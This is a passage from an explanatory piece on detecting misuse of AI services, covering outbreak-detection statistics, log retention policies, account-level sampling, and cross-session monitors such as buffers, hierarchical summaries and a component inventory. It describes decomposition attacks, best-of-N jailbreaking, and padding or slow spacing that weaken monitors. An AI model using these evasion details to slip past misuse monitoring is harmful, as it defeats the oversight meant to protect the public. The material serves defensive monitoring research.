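To judge whether 900 is unusual, the method shuffles the dates among the cases and records the highest score anywhere in the shuffled data. *Influence of Spatial Resolution on Space-Time Disease Cluster Detection* describes the usual procedure, which repeats this 999 times. If the real score is the fourth highest of the 1,000 scores, including itself, its *p*-value is 4/1,000.

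The expected count uses both totals, so the scan adjusts for permanent differences between areas and for changes that affect all areas together. *Laboratory-Based Prospective Surveillance for Community Outbreaks of Shigella spp. in Argentina* relied on this to handle seasons and days of the week without modelling them. A weekend dip in use of an AI service would cancel out in the same way, but so would a misuse campaign spread evenly over all the groups, because it would raise the expected counts along with the actual ones.

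A scan still has a maximum window length. *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection*, a study of New York City's surveillance, tested windows of 1 to 30 days, chosen to suit its simulated outbreaks. Using a cylinder also assumes that a cluster covers the same area for its whole duration. Costa and Kulldorff (2014), in *Maximum linkage space-time permutation scan statistics for disease outbreak detection*, replaced the cylinder with irregular clusters built from a network of links. This suits logs better than circles on a map because accounts have links but no natural geography.

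### Where the baseline comes from

All these methods require a baseline for what is normal. In the example, the baseline was a known average of 100, but public-health agencies have to estimate it from past counts that may include outbreaks.

The Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS) of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention needs very little history. Its simplest test, C1, is

C1 = (today's count − average of the previous 7 days) / standard deviation of those 7 days.

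C2 uses the same formula but skips the two most recent days, so its baseline runs from nine days ago to three days ago. Both raise an alarm above 3. C3 adds up the amounts by which C2 exceeded 1 on each of the last three days and raises an alarm above 2. If C2 was 1.8, 1.5 and 1.9, C3 is 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.9 = 2.2, so it raises an alarm even though C2 never reached 3.

C2 leaves a gap between its baseline and the current count because an outbreak that enters the baseline raises the level that counts as normal. *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (Salmon, Schumacher and Höhle, 2014) shows this with German *Salmonella* cases. C1, applied to weekly counts, detected a 2011 outbreak caused by sprouts, but that outbreak then raised the alarm limit so much that a smaller outbreak just afterwards would have gone unnoticed.

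A slow rise is harder to detect than a sudden one. If the count starts at 100 flags a day and rises by three every day, it reaches 190 after 30 days. But the C1 baseline has risen too, to an average of 178, so C1 shows an excess of only 12, and C2 shows 18. Both are well below three standard deviations and stay there as long as the rise continues at that pace. With a gap of 30 days, the baseline would predate the rise, and the excess would be the full 90, or about nine standard deviations. The gap has to be about as long as the campaign to keep the campaign out of the baseline.

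European agencies mostly use the *Farrington algorithm*, which predicts the current week from several years of data. The original version takes the same calendar week in each past year, plus a few weeks on either side. With five years and three weeks either side, that gives 5 × 7 = 35 earlier counts. It then fits a trend to them. The improved version, *Farrington Flexible*, uses all the weeks and adds a seasonal term with ten levels:

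log(expected count) = *θ* + *β* × week + seasonal level.

Real cases often come in clumps, which makes counts vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. The variance is therefore *φ* times the expected count, where *φ* is at least 1. If *φ* were 2 in the example with 100 flags a day, the excess in the 30-day window would fall from 5.5 standard deviations to 3.9.

Farrington Flexible also gives past weeks less weight if their counts were far above the fitted curve, so old outbreaks distort the baseline less. In the software that Salmon and colleagues describe, it can leave the most recent 26 weeks out of the baseline altogether. An alarm follows when

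(actual count − expected count) / (upper limit − expected count) ≥ 1.

If the expected count is 100 and the limit is 130, a count of 124 scores 0.8 and raises no alarm.

### Which methods work best

*Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* (Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues, 2019) compares EARS and Farrington Flexible with RAMMIE, a method that English health authorities use for daily data. RAMMIE estimates the effects of weekdays, months and public holidays. The researchers ran 100 seven-year simulations for each of 16 kinds of daily data, such as calls about diarrhoea and insect bites, and added outbreaks of four sizes, each lasting about three weeks.

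Among the versions that raised no alarm on more than 90% of outbreak-free days, Farrington Flexible had the highest sensitivity, meaning the share of outbreak days with an alarm. RAMMIE had the best chance of raising at least one alarm during an outbreak and typically did so two to three days earlier. RAMMIE's advantage matters more to an operator that needs only one alarm to start an investigation. Part of that advantage may arise because Noufaily and colleagues adapted the other two methods to daily data by using seven-day totals, which respond slowly to a new outbreak.

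A comparison on real disease data shows the effect of the baseline's length more clearly. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* compared EARS with CUSUMs for a mosquito-borne disease in Western Australia. The table shows the results at about one false alarm in 200 days, with delays adjusted to account for missed outbreaks.

| Method | Outbreaks detected | Detected within 7 days | Median delay |
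|---|---|---|---|
| EARS C1 | 53% | 13% | 34 days |
| EARS C2 | 53% | 33% | 32 days |
| EARS C3 | 60% | 40% | 32 days |
| CUSUM, 7-day baseline | 87% | 40% | 14 days |
| CUSUM, 14-day baseline | 93% | 33% | 11 days |
| CUSUM, 28-day baseline | 100% | 60% | 5 days |

Accumulating evidence made the largest difference, and a longer baseline helped further. The percentages are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests there were only 15 outbreaks, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. The ranking changed under a stricter limit of one false alarm in 1,000 days, where the CUSUM with the seven-day baseline detected the most outbreaks within a week, though only 27%.

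### Why AI logs have no settled normal

An AI company's products change too quickly for it to compare this July with the previous five, as a disease agency can. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a list of the company's most capable models, shows new ones on June 9, August 31 and November 9, 2026, at intervals of 83 and 70 days. Each new model attracts different users and makes different tasks possible, so last year's traffic is a poor guide to what is normal now. Weekday patterns probably carry over from one model to the next, but a yearly seasonal curve would have to be based on traffic from models that most customers no longer use.

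Ordinary growth can also look like a campaign. If harmless interest in industrial control systems grows by 5% a month, daily flags rise from 100 to 110 in two months, the same increase the example campaign caused. Dividing flags by total traffic corrects for growth of the whole service, but not for a change in what people ask about.

The screen also changes. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it had repeatedly changed its real-time classifiers to make them more robust and cheaper to run. On the fictitious service, an update that moved the false positive rate from 0.50% to 0.51% would add 1,000 flags a day. That is about 4.5 standard deviations of the daily total, and about 3.5 times the 285 flags that Campaign A adds.

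A short, recent baseline adapts quickly to a new model, but it also counts a slow misuse campaign as normal activity. A long baseline that leaves a gap before the current period excludes the campaign, but it may reflect an outdated version of the product. If the operator has kept old conversations, one remedy is to run the new screen over them and recalculate the baseline.

### Retention as a hard limit

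A monitor cannot look back further than the operator's logs go. If the operator deletes conversations after 30 days, a reviewer who opens Campaign C's account will find only eight or nine of its 52 conversations. If it takes ten to recognise the plan, nobody can recognise it from the stored text, however much the operator spends on review.

Deletion can also shorten the baseline. Suppose the operator deletes its counts along with the conversations and has only 30 days of both. It has to split those days between the window it tests and the baseline it compares with, and the baseline average is now uncertain. The best split is 15 days each, which gives the example campaign an excess of 2.7 standard deviations instead of 5.5. With 120 days of counts, split into a 30-day window and a 90-day baseline, the excess would be 4.7.

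Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, including for business customers who previously had zero data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as state espionage, data extortion and best-of-N jailbreaking. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works. Anthropic's August risk report, cited by ai.rud.is, describes a more ordinary threat, in which attackers use a customer's stolen account or key against that same customer. Anthropic had caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time.

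These threats need windows of very different lengths. A 30-day window is ample for detecting hundreds of variations of one prompt, which could arrive within an hour, but it is less adequate for biological weapons. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic expected that a non-expert would need help across dozens of queries over "weeks if not months". If someone spread 36 queries evenly over 12 weeks, a 30-day log would contain no more than about 13 of them at any time.

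Anthropic acknowledges that someone might instead get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help. thezvi considers this a serious possibility, because a person may be stuck on just one step that a single answer could solve. In that case, a longer window would add nothing. The February report also said Anthropic had given offline monitoring a lower priority because it had not led to enough useful action. By June, Anthropic was justifying retention by the kind of analysis that only offline monitoring can do.

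Nobody has published a derivation of the 30-day storage period. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic argues for storing data for "a meaningful period of time" without claiming that 30 days is mathematically necessary.

Anthropic can keep conversations that it flags for longer than 30 days, and *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* puts the maximum at two years. If a screen flags most of Campaign C, its early conversations will still be stored when the later ones arrive. If the screen flags the campaign no more often than harmless traffic, it will probably save none of the 52. The 30-day limit therefore matters most for the slow campaigns that a screen is worst at recognising.

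### What the providers keep

OpenAI also keeps API logs for abuse monitoring for 30 days by default, but its terms specify "up to 30 days", whereas Anthropic's specify at least 30. Only a minimum guarantees that a monitor can look back that far. OpenAI still offers approved customers zero data retention for its most capable models. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that its existing safety systems for these customers judge each interaction separately, so they cannot look back beyond a single interaction.

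The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. A person asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access and which security tools can detect it in another. Each conversation looks like ordinary research, but together they suggest an attack. OpenAI's answer, Private Safety Processing, lets automated systems search related interactions in storage the customer controls. OpenAI receives the type and severity of a suspected risk, but its staff do not see the text.

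Anthropic moved in a similar direction in September 2026, when *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that stores activity data in the customer's cloud account. Customers can choose to encrypt the data with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this data and send any flags to the customer, whose staff can review them. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models, the generally available part of the top tier, with zero retention.

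| Arrangement | Stored content | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, most capable models | Prompts and outputs | At least 30 days; longer for safety investigations or legal duties |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Activity data, in the customer's cloud if it chooses | Rolling window of unstated length |
| OpenAI, default | Prompts, responses and classifier results | Up to 30 days; longer if the law or safety requires it |
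| OpenAI, zero data retention | None, except images flagged as possible child abuse | None |
| OpenAI, zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | Content in storage the customer controls | None stated |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention, for specific customers | Content that classifiers flag, which staff may read | None stated |

Customer-held storage solves part of the problem by extending the window beyond a single request. A bank's security team, for example, is well placed to recognise a stolen key in its own logs. Customer-held storage is less suitable when the customer misuses the model, because alerts would go to that same customer. Anthropic says its real-time classifiers and other enforcement still apply. A campaign spread across several customers would also be harder to detect, since no single customer's staff would see all of it.

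The window length, which is unstated, determines what an attacker could hide by spacing out activity, as Help Net Security points out. Publishing the exact length would help customers judge the system, but it would also help attackers decide how far apart to space their activity.

### The case against keeping more

The main objection to keeping logs indefinitely to help detection is that thieves can steal stored conversations and courts can demand them. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* describes a copyright suit by *The New York Times* in which a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero retention, because it had never kept their data.

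Law firms, hospitals and banks also owe the people whose information they handle a duty to keep it from outsiders. A provider's promise not to train on that information does not meet this duty. The Next Web adds that storage by the provider is hard to approve under European data protection law. It also notes that the surveillance company Flock Safety cut its data retention period to seven days in August 2026, after dozens of cases of police abuse.

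The companies' discretion is another worry. Neither AI company has published its exact criteria for calling a conversation "unsafe", so customers cannot predict which conversations will be stored longer or reviewed by a person. If the fictitious service kept every flagged conversation for two years, it would accumulate about 37 million, of which only 1 in 527 would be misuse.

Strict retention can also drive away the traffic it is supposed to protect. Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 under the 30-day rule, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI benchmarks, declined to run its verified tests to avoid exposing its private questions. Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and to hurt its business if competitors did not follow.

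Anthropic responds by restricting access instead of shortening storage. By default, none of its staff can read retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. These measures reduce the risk from curious or careless employees but do not prevent a court order. Encryption keys held by the customer restrict access further, though some software must still decrypt the text to analyse it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* draws this distinction between what a company's employees can see and what its systems can.

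### Keeping scores instead of text

An operator could also delete the text and keep something smaller, such as a risk score, a short summary or a running total. A CUSUM needs only one stored number, so it can accumulate evidence for years after the conversations are deleted. Keeping daily counts for each subject would preserve the baseline with little loss of privacy. Summaries hold more evidence than scores, but a summary of a medical or legal conversation can be nearly as sensitive as the original.

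Scores are limited because they preserve only what the screen recognised at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that illustrates the risk. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use switched off both the blocking and the logging of flags on platforms where about 50,000 contractors gave feedback on Anthropic's models, so there were no scores to go back to.

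Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it ran a newer model over every message the contractors had sent. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. If the company had deleted the text after 30 days, it could have checked only the last of the eleven months.

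As a compromise, the operator could delete most text on schedule but keep a random sample for longer. If it kept 1% of conversations for a year, it could run each new screen over them, recalculate the baseline and look for kinds of misuse that the old screen had missed. The sample would have a 41% chance of including at least one conversation from Campaign C. OpenAI has a related arrangement for some customers, under which it may keep flagged content and a sample of requests in encrypted form for automated safety review.

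## What changes when the account, not the conversation, is the unit?

All 52 conversations of Campaign C come from one account. A long window keeps them, but a reviewer who samples conversations one at a time will almost never see several of them together. An operator can avoid this problem by sampling and judging whole accounts. The choice of unit affects measurement as well as detection, because the same harm has different rates among conversations and accounts.

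### One harm, two rates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of weekly ChatGPT users, and the share of messages, that show signs of mental distress. The estimates show how much a measured rate depends on the unit, though they concern distress rather than misuse.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Ratio |
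|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 7 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 5 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 3 |

The two rates are related by how many of the messages come from each affected user:

share of messages = share of users × (affected messages per affected user / all messages per average user).

For psychosis or mania, the number of affected messages per affected user is therefore about a seventh of the average user's total. If the average user sent 70 messages a week, an affected user would average ten affected messages. This estimate is very approximate because of rounding: 0.01% could stand for anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, so the fraction could be anywhere from about a fifteenth to a quarter. The comparison is less meaningful for suicide, because OpenAI counted only explicit signs for users but both explicit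 and implicit signs for messages.

A rate per user also needs a stated period. More users would show a sign of misuse at least once over a month than over a shorter period, while the share of messages showing one could stay the same.

Misuse can be more or less common among accounts than among conversations. The fictitious service has 700 misuse conversations in an ordinary week. If each came from a different account, about 1 account in 2,900 would be involved. If seven accounts had 100 each, about 1 in 290,000 would be. The rate per conversation is 1 in 100,000 in both cases. An operator that closed a few very active accounts could halve the rate per conversation but hardly change the rate per account.

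A random sample of conversations can estimate the rate per account only if the operator weights the conversations. On the day of Campaign A, its account has 300 conversations and an average account has five, so a random draw is 60 times as likely to come from that account as from an average one. The operator corrects for this by dividing each sampled conversation's weight by the number of conversations in its account.

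### Conversations from the same account repeat each other

Reviewers learn less about the whole service from reading 35 conversations from one account than from reading one conversation from each of 35 accounts. Someone who has misused the service once is much more likely than other users to have done so again, so the later conversations partly repeat what the first one showed.

Statisticians measure this resemblance with the *intraclass correlation*, *ρ*. It is 0 if conversations from the same account are no more alike than any others, and 1 if every account is either all misuse or all harmless. If *p* is the base rate and *c* is the chance that a second conversation from the account of a known misuse conversation is also misuse, then

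*ρ* = (*c* − *p*) / (1 − *p*).

When misuse is rare, *ρ* is almost equal to *c*. Suppose *c* is 30%. If reviewers read *b* conversations from each sampled account, the variance of their estimate grows by a factor called the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (*b* − 1)*ρ*.

Dividing the number of conversations by the design effect gives the size of an equally informative sample with one conversation per account. The table applies this to one day's 20,000 reviews.

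| Conversations read per account | Accounts | Design effect | Equivalent independent conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 1 | 20,000 |
| 5 | 4,000 | 2.2 | about 9,100 |
| 35 | about 570 | 11.2 | about 1,800 |

The rule of three puts the base rate below about 1 in 6,700 if 20,000 conversations from different accounts are all clean. If those conversations came from only 570 accounts, the upper limit would be about 1 in 600. An operator that reads whole accounts but applies the rule of three to the number of conversations will greatly overstate its certainty.

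Drawing conversations at random from all traffic mostly avoids the problem. If all accounts were equally active, fewer than 1% of the day's 20,000 sampled conversations would come from the same account as another conversation in the sample.

### Keeping the pieces together

Conversations from the same account resemble each other, which makes sampling whole accounts inefficient for measurement but useful for detection, because a reviewer can see related conversations together. Suppose recognising a campaign takes *k* particular conversations, all from one account. A random sample of a fraction *f* of conversations contains all of them with probability *fᵏ*, while a random sample of the same fraction of accounts contains them with probability *f*, however large *k* is. With *f* = 0.2% and *k* = 5, the probability is about 1 in 31 trillion when sampling conversations and 1 in 500 when sampling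 accounts.

In practice, any five of Campaign C's 52 conversations might be enough, which improves the odds to about 1 in 13 million. The table compares the two plans, each of which reads about 20,000 conversations a day. The second plan follows 0.2% of accounts, or 4,000, for the whole half-year and reads all their conversations.

| Pieces needed | Campaign A, sampling conversations | Campaign C, sampling conversations | Either campaign, following accounts |
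|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 10% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 12% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 0.04% | 1 in 13 million | 0.2% |

Sampling conversations is much better than following accounts when one piece is enough. For Campaign C, following accounts becomes the better plan when three pieces are needed, and when five are needed it is about 26,000 times as likely to succeed as sampling conversations. For Campaign B, the two plans give identical results because each account holds only one conversation.

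The comparison assumes that reviewers never look beyond the sample. If a single conversation seems odd enough for them to open the rest of the account, conversation sampling has up to a 10% chance of finding Campaign C. Following accounts is worth the effort only when each conversation looks harmless by itself.

A 0.2% chance is still very low, and to raise it to 50%, reviewers would have to read half of all traffic. Reviewing whole accounts therefore helps most when an automatic system can assess every account and people read only the few it flags.

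### Following the same accounts or drawing new ones

A *panel* is a fixed set of accounts that reviewers follow over time. The operator could instead draw a fresh 0.2% of accounts every day and read only that day's conversations. This works as well as a panel for Campaign A, since all 300 of its conversations fall on one day. For Campaign C, it's no better than sampling single conversations, because no day contains more than one or two of the campaign's 52 conversations.

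Over 26 weeks, fresh samples would include about 31% of accounts on at least one day, whereas the panel would cover the same 0.2% throughout. The operator could compromise by replacing part of the panel regularly, as many labour-force surveys do. If each account stayed for eight weeks and the operator replaced an eighth of the panel every week, the chance of collecting at least five pieces of Campaign C would rise from 0.2% to about 0.7%, with the same amount of reading. Shorter stays cover more accounts, but each stay must be long enough to collect the pieces, and the operator must keep logs for at least that long.

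For measurement, the better design depends on the question. Suppose an operator compares the average number of flags per account in two months. If *σ*² is the variance between accounts, *n* the number of accounts sampled each month, and *r* the correlation between the same account's numbers in the two months, a panel gives

variance of the estimated change = 2*σ*²(1 − *r*)/*n*.

With fresh samples, *r* is effectively 0. If *r* is 0.8 in the panel, the variance of the change is 80% lower than with fresh samples, which would need five times as many accounts to match it. The panel is worse for estimating the average level over both months. Its variance is then 1.8 times that of fresh samples, because the second month partly repeats the first.

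A panel drawn in January contains no accounts opened in February, so each new account should get the same chance of joining. If the operator closes the panel accounts in which it finds misuse, the panel gradually comes to contain less misuse than the rest of the service. A single large business in the panel could also use up the day's review budget.

### Turning many conversations into one verdict

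A monitor that evaluates every account has to combine the results from each account's conversations. It could take the highest risk score, add up the scores, count the flags, or list the distinct components of an attack that the account has obtained (a *union*). In the invented example below, the screen flags any conversation with a score above 0.5.

| Account | Maximum | Sum | Flags | Distinct components |
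|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user: 35 harmless conversations scoring 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| Heavy user: 696 harmless conversations scoring 0.01, and 4 false alarms on one subject scoring 0.6 | 0.60 | 9.36 | 4 | 1 |
| Blatant misuser: 34 harmless conversations scoring 0.01, and 1 request scoring 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.33 | 1 | 1 |
| Patient misuser: 30 harmless conversations scoring 0.01, and 5 that each supply a different component, scoring 0.3 | 0.30 | 1.80 | 0 | 5 |

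Ranking accounts by the maximum identifies the blatant misuser but places the patient misuser below the harmless heavy user. Ranking by the sum or the count puts the heavy user first. Only the union identifies the patient misuser, and it works only if someone has listed the right components in advance.

The bias against heavy users is large even with a good screen. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, a harmless account with 35 conversations a week has a 16% chance of at least one flag that week, and one with 700 has a 97% chance. Requiring three flags reduces the lighter account's chance to about 0.07%, but the heavy account still has a 68% chance of reaching three in any given week.

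*Mining personal banking data to detect fraud* (Hand, 2007) criticises a well-known consumer credit organisation for a similar practice. The organisation judged its detectors by the accounts they flagged, and counted an account as flagged if at least one of its transactions was. Any account will be flagged if the bank examines enough transactions. The measure also ignored how late the alarm came. Hand proposes counting individual payments up to the first correct alarm, so that a detector loses credit for every fraudulent payment it misses before then.

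One correction is to compare each account's flags with the number its traffic should produce by chance. The account with 700 conversations should average 3.5 false flags a week, with a standard deviation of about 1.9, so it would need ten flags to exceed a limit set three standard deviations above that average. This protects honest heavy users, but it also lets a misuser hide several flagged conversations among many harmless ones.

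Misusers could hide even more easily if the monitor treated every harmless conversation as evidence of innocence. A flag from the fictitious screen multiplies the odds of misuse by 190. If the monitor assumes that a misuser's conversations are all misuse, each unflagged one divides the odds by about 20, because the screen would miss only 5% of them. Two unflagged conversations would then cancel a flag, so a misuser who also used the service for ordinary work would appear innocent even without trying to hide.

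### How banks add up card payments

Banks have combined evidence within accounts for decades. A bank can learn little from a €50 payment by itself, but the payment may be suspicious if it comes from a new country and follows several large ones. *Feature engineering strategies for credit card fraud detection* (Correa Bahnsen, Aouada and colleagues, 2016) describes the usual method, *transaction aggregation*. For each new payment, the bank counts and totals the same customer's payments over a preceding period, such as 24 hours. It can repeat this for payments of the same type or from the same country.

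In one example, a customer makes three transactions in Luxembourg totalling €900 within about four hours. A €50 payment from Germany follows a little after midnight. The record for the 24 hours before that payment shows three transactions worth €900, but none of the same type and in the same country as the new one. A classifier that receives these totals along with the payment can learn which combinations tend to mean fraud.

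Hand describes an early test by his colleague Chris Whitrow. The data covered 175 million transactions by 16.8 million accounts over four months in 2005, and 5,946 of the accounts had suffered fraud at shop terminals. Whitrow compared seven kinds of classifier, giving them either single transactions or records that combined one, three or seven days of activity. Aggregation improved detection in many cases but not all, and the length of the period had a large effect. Aggregation worked particularly well with random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Aggregated records also need less precise labels, since the bank only has to know that fraud occurred during the period, not which payments were fraudulent. But a classifier working from daily or weekly records reacts more slowly than one that classifies each payment as it arrives.

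Correa Bahnsen and colleagues tested the idea on 236,735 European card transactions from 2012 and 2013. They measured *savings*, which is the value of the fraud caught minus the cost of handling alerts, as a share of all fraud losses. In every comparison, classifiers that used aggregated records saved more than those that used only single payments. The size of the gain is less clear, because the paper describes the average improvement from using both kinds of information as a doubling in one place and as an increase of 201%, which would be a tripling, in another. The researchers had also chosen a subset in which 1.5% of transactions were fraudulent, far more than in the full data, so the savings may not carry over to ordinary traffic.

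Account histories take work to maintain. According to *Interleaved Sequence RNNs for Fraud Detection* (2020), developers have to keep refining cardholder profiles while they build a model, and then process them efficiently in production. AI accounts would be harder to profile than cards, because a payment has an amount, a place and a type of shop, whereas a conversation can be about anything. An operator can easily count a user's conversations, but it has to keep some information about their content to tell whether five of them are related.

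### Remembering the most suspicious prompts

One option is to keep the user's most suspicious prompts. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested this against *decomposition attacks*, in which someone splits a harmful task into innocent-looking questions, asks a strong model each one separately, and has a weaker, unrestricted model assemble the answers. Asking OpenAI's GPT-5 harmful biology questions directly produced the right answer 1.3% of the time, because the model nearly always refused. An improved version of the attack produced the right answer 50.6% of the time.

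They measured detection with the *AUC*, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Given one prompt at a time, Meta's Llama Guard classifier scored 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks but 0.60 on the pieces of decomposed tasks. Training it on examples of both attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

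The simplest way to judge users is to give a model their most recent prompts. An attacker can defeat this by asking enough harmless questions that the harmful ones are no longer among the most recent. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues therefore had the trained Llama Guard score every prompt, and gave each user's 30 highest-scoring prompts to a model that judged the user. Harmless questions mostly stay out of those 30, however many the attacker asks.

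| Model that makes the judgement | AUC for single prompts | AUC for users, with the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, trained on the attacks | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The larger model gained much more than the small classifier, which suggests that recognising a pattern across prompts takes reasoning ability the classifier lacks. Both models date from 2024, so current ones might do better. Padding still partly worked, and it considerably increased false alarms for every detector tested.

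An AUC of 0.86 means that, on average, 14% of harmless users look more suspicious than a randomly chosen attacker. For the fictitious service's 2 million accounts, that is about 280,000 harmless users. Attackers should be easier to detect in real traffic in one respect, because the test's harmless prompts were also about dangerous subjects, which most people don't ask about. But the test's "users" were random collections of up to 400 prompts, not real people with consistent interests, so the result is at best a rough guide to performance on real accounts.

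### Summaries of summaries

Anthropic's hierarchical summarization keeps a little of everything, whereas a buffer keeps a few prompts in full and drops the rest. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues explain in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* that the company built it for the October 2024 launch of a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. A request to click a button on a website could be part of software testing or a "click farm" that defrauds advertisers with thousands of fake clicks. A classifier that reduces each interaction to one score can't tell the two apart, and adding up the scores doesn't help.

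Each interaction can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, but it is reduced to a summary of a few hundred. The summary records what the user wanted, what happened in the real world, and details such as the language. Hundreds of these summaries, typically from one user, fit into a single prompt. The model uses them to write a report on how that person uses Claude, assign a level of harm, and cite representative interactions. At 300 tokens each, summaries of all 52 conversations in Campaign C would total about 16,000 tokens, which fits easily in a current model's context window.

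Staff read the report first. If it seems to show a violation, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of the others, in case the report cites only the worst examples. The model also has instructions to flag obvious harm that nobody listed in advance. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the specification did not explicitly cover.

Anthropic's staff judged 96% of the individual summaries accurate enough to decide whether an interaction was harmful, and 98% complete enough. If recognising a plan takes five particular conversations, and omissions are independent, all five summaries would be complete about 90% of the time. The true figure could be lower for a slow campaign, because the raters checked whether each summary contained what mattered in that interaction, and a detail may matter only because of a conversation three months later.

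Sumers and colleagues call the user-level reports highly reliable but give no sensitivity or false positive rate for them. They say the system caught both attempted and actual misuse, and that the most harmful behaviour they found, apart from known testers, was a limited amount of advertising spam. This is somewhat reassuring about the early users of one feature, but it does not establish how well the system would recognise a determined person who spread a plan over half a year.

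OpenAI uses a narrower form of memory to change ChatGPT's replies. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", which are short factual notes, kept for a limited time, about serious warning signs in earlier conversations. In tests that spread the signs over several conversations, OpenAI's measure of safe responses improved by 52% for threats to other people and by 39% for suicide and self-harm. The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. OpenAI may later explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

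### An inventory of capabilities

With both buffers and summaries, a model must decide early what to keep. Isak and Dressman (2026) argue in *Magnet* that nobody can make that decision reliably, because a harmless login page or piece of email software becomes incriminating only when the same person obtains the other parts of a fraud. They also distrust stated intentions, which a user can easily disguise, so their detector uses only the AI system's outputs.

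Experts first divide each kind of attack into the components it requires. After every session, a language model marks each component 1 if the assistant's outputs contain it and 0 if they don't. The detector then combines an account's sessions with a logical OR, so a component counts as present if it appeared in any of them.

| Session | Components produced | Inventory so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 0 |
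| 2 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 0 |
| 3 | 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 0 |
| 4 | 0 1 1 0 0 | 1 1 1 0 0 |

The harmless second session and the repeated component in the third leave the inventory unchanged. When the inventory contains a large enough share of any attack's components, the detector flags the user and lists them.

To create test data, Isak and Dressman had nine models work on two harmful tasks, a phishing scam and a homemade incendiary weapon. They counted an attack as successful if it yielded at least half the items on a checklist. The average success rate was 18.7% when the attacker put everything in one request, 26% when they spread the request over a conversation, and 37.4% when they sent each part to a new session. Some models resisted equally well in all three conditions.

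They then compared three detectors on 336 test cases. The first judged each session separately. The second used the compressed-history approach, keeping the 20 messages most similar to descriptions of known attacks and judging them together. The third was Magnet.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| Compressed history | 72.0% | 94.5% |
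| Magnet | 75.0% | about 95% |

Most of the benefit came from looking across sessions at all. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 168 attacks and 168 harmless cases, in which Magnet would have caught 126 attacks and the compressed history 121. A difference of five attacks is too small to show that either method is better.

A stronger argument for the inventory is that attackers should find it harder to overload. Isak and Dressman copied the messages from one attack session many times to fill the compressed history's 20 places. With 25 times as many messages, the share of attacks caught by the compressed history fell from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's share fell from 73% to 66%. But the trend was uneven, and at 15 times as many messages the compressed history caught 71% and Magnet 62%. In theory, copies should not affect an inventory, so Magnet's variation probably comes from inconsistent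 marking by the language model.

The evidence on harmless padding is less clear. According to the paper's introduction, padding weakens the compressed history, but according to the results section, all the detectors were relatively unaffected.

An inventory can also produce false alarms for heavy users, because components stay on it indefinitely. Suppose each harmless conversation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing any given component of a five-part attack. An average account, with 35 conversations a week, has a 0.04% chance of accumulating three or more components in its first week and a 68% chance within 26 weeks. Letting old components expire would reduce these false alarms, but it would also let people avoid detection by spreading their misuse over a longer period.

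The test's false alarm rate would also be far too high for automatic action. The percentages imply that six of the 168 harmless cases were flagged. At that rate, about 71,000 of the fictitious service's 2 million accounts would be flagged. Magnet finds only attacks whose components experts have listed. Summaries are better for discovering new attacks, and reviewers could use patterns they find there to add entries to the inventory.

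### When an account is not a person

All these methods assume that one account belongs to one person or organisation with consistent purposes. Businesses often break this assumption when they build an app on an AI model and send all their customers' requests through one key, the secret code that gives the app access to the model.

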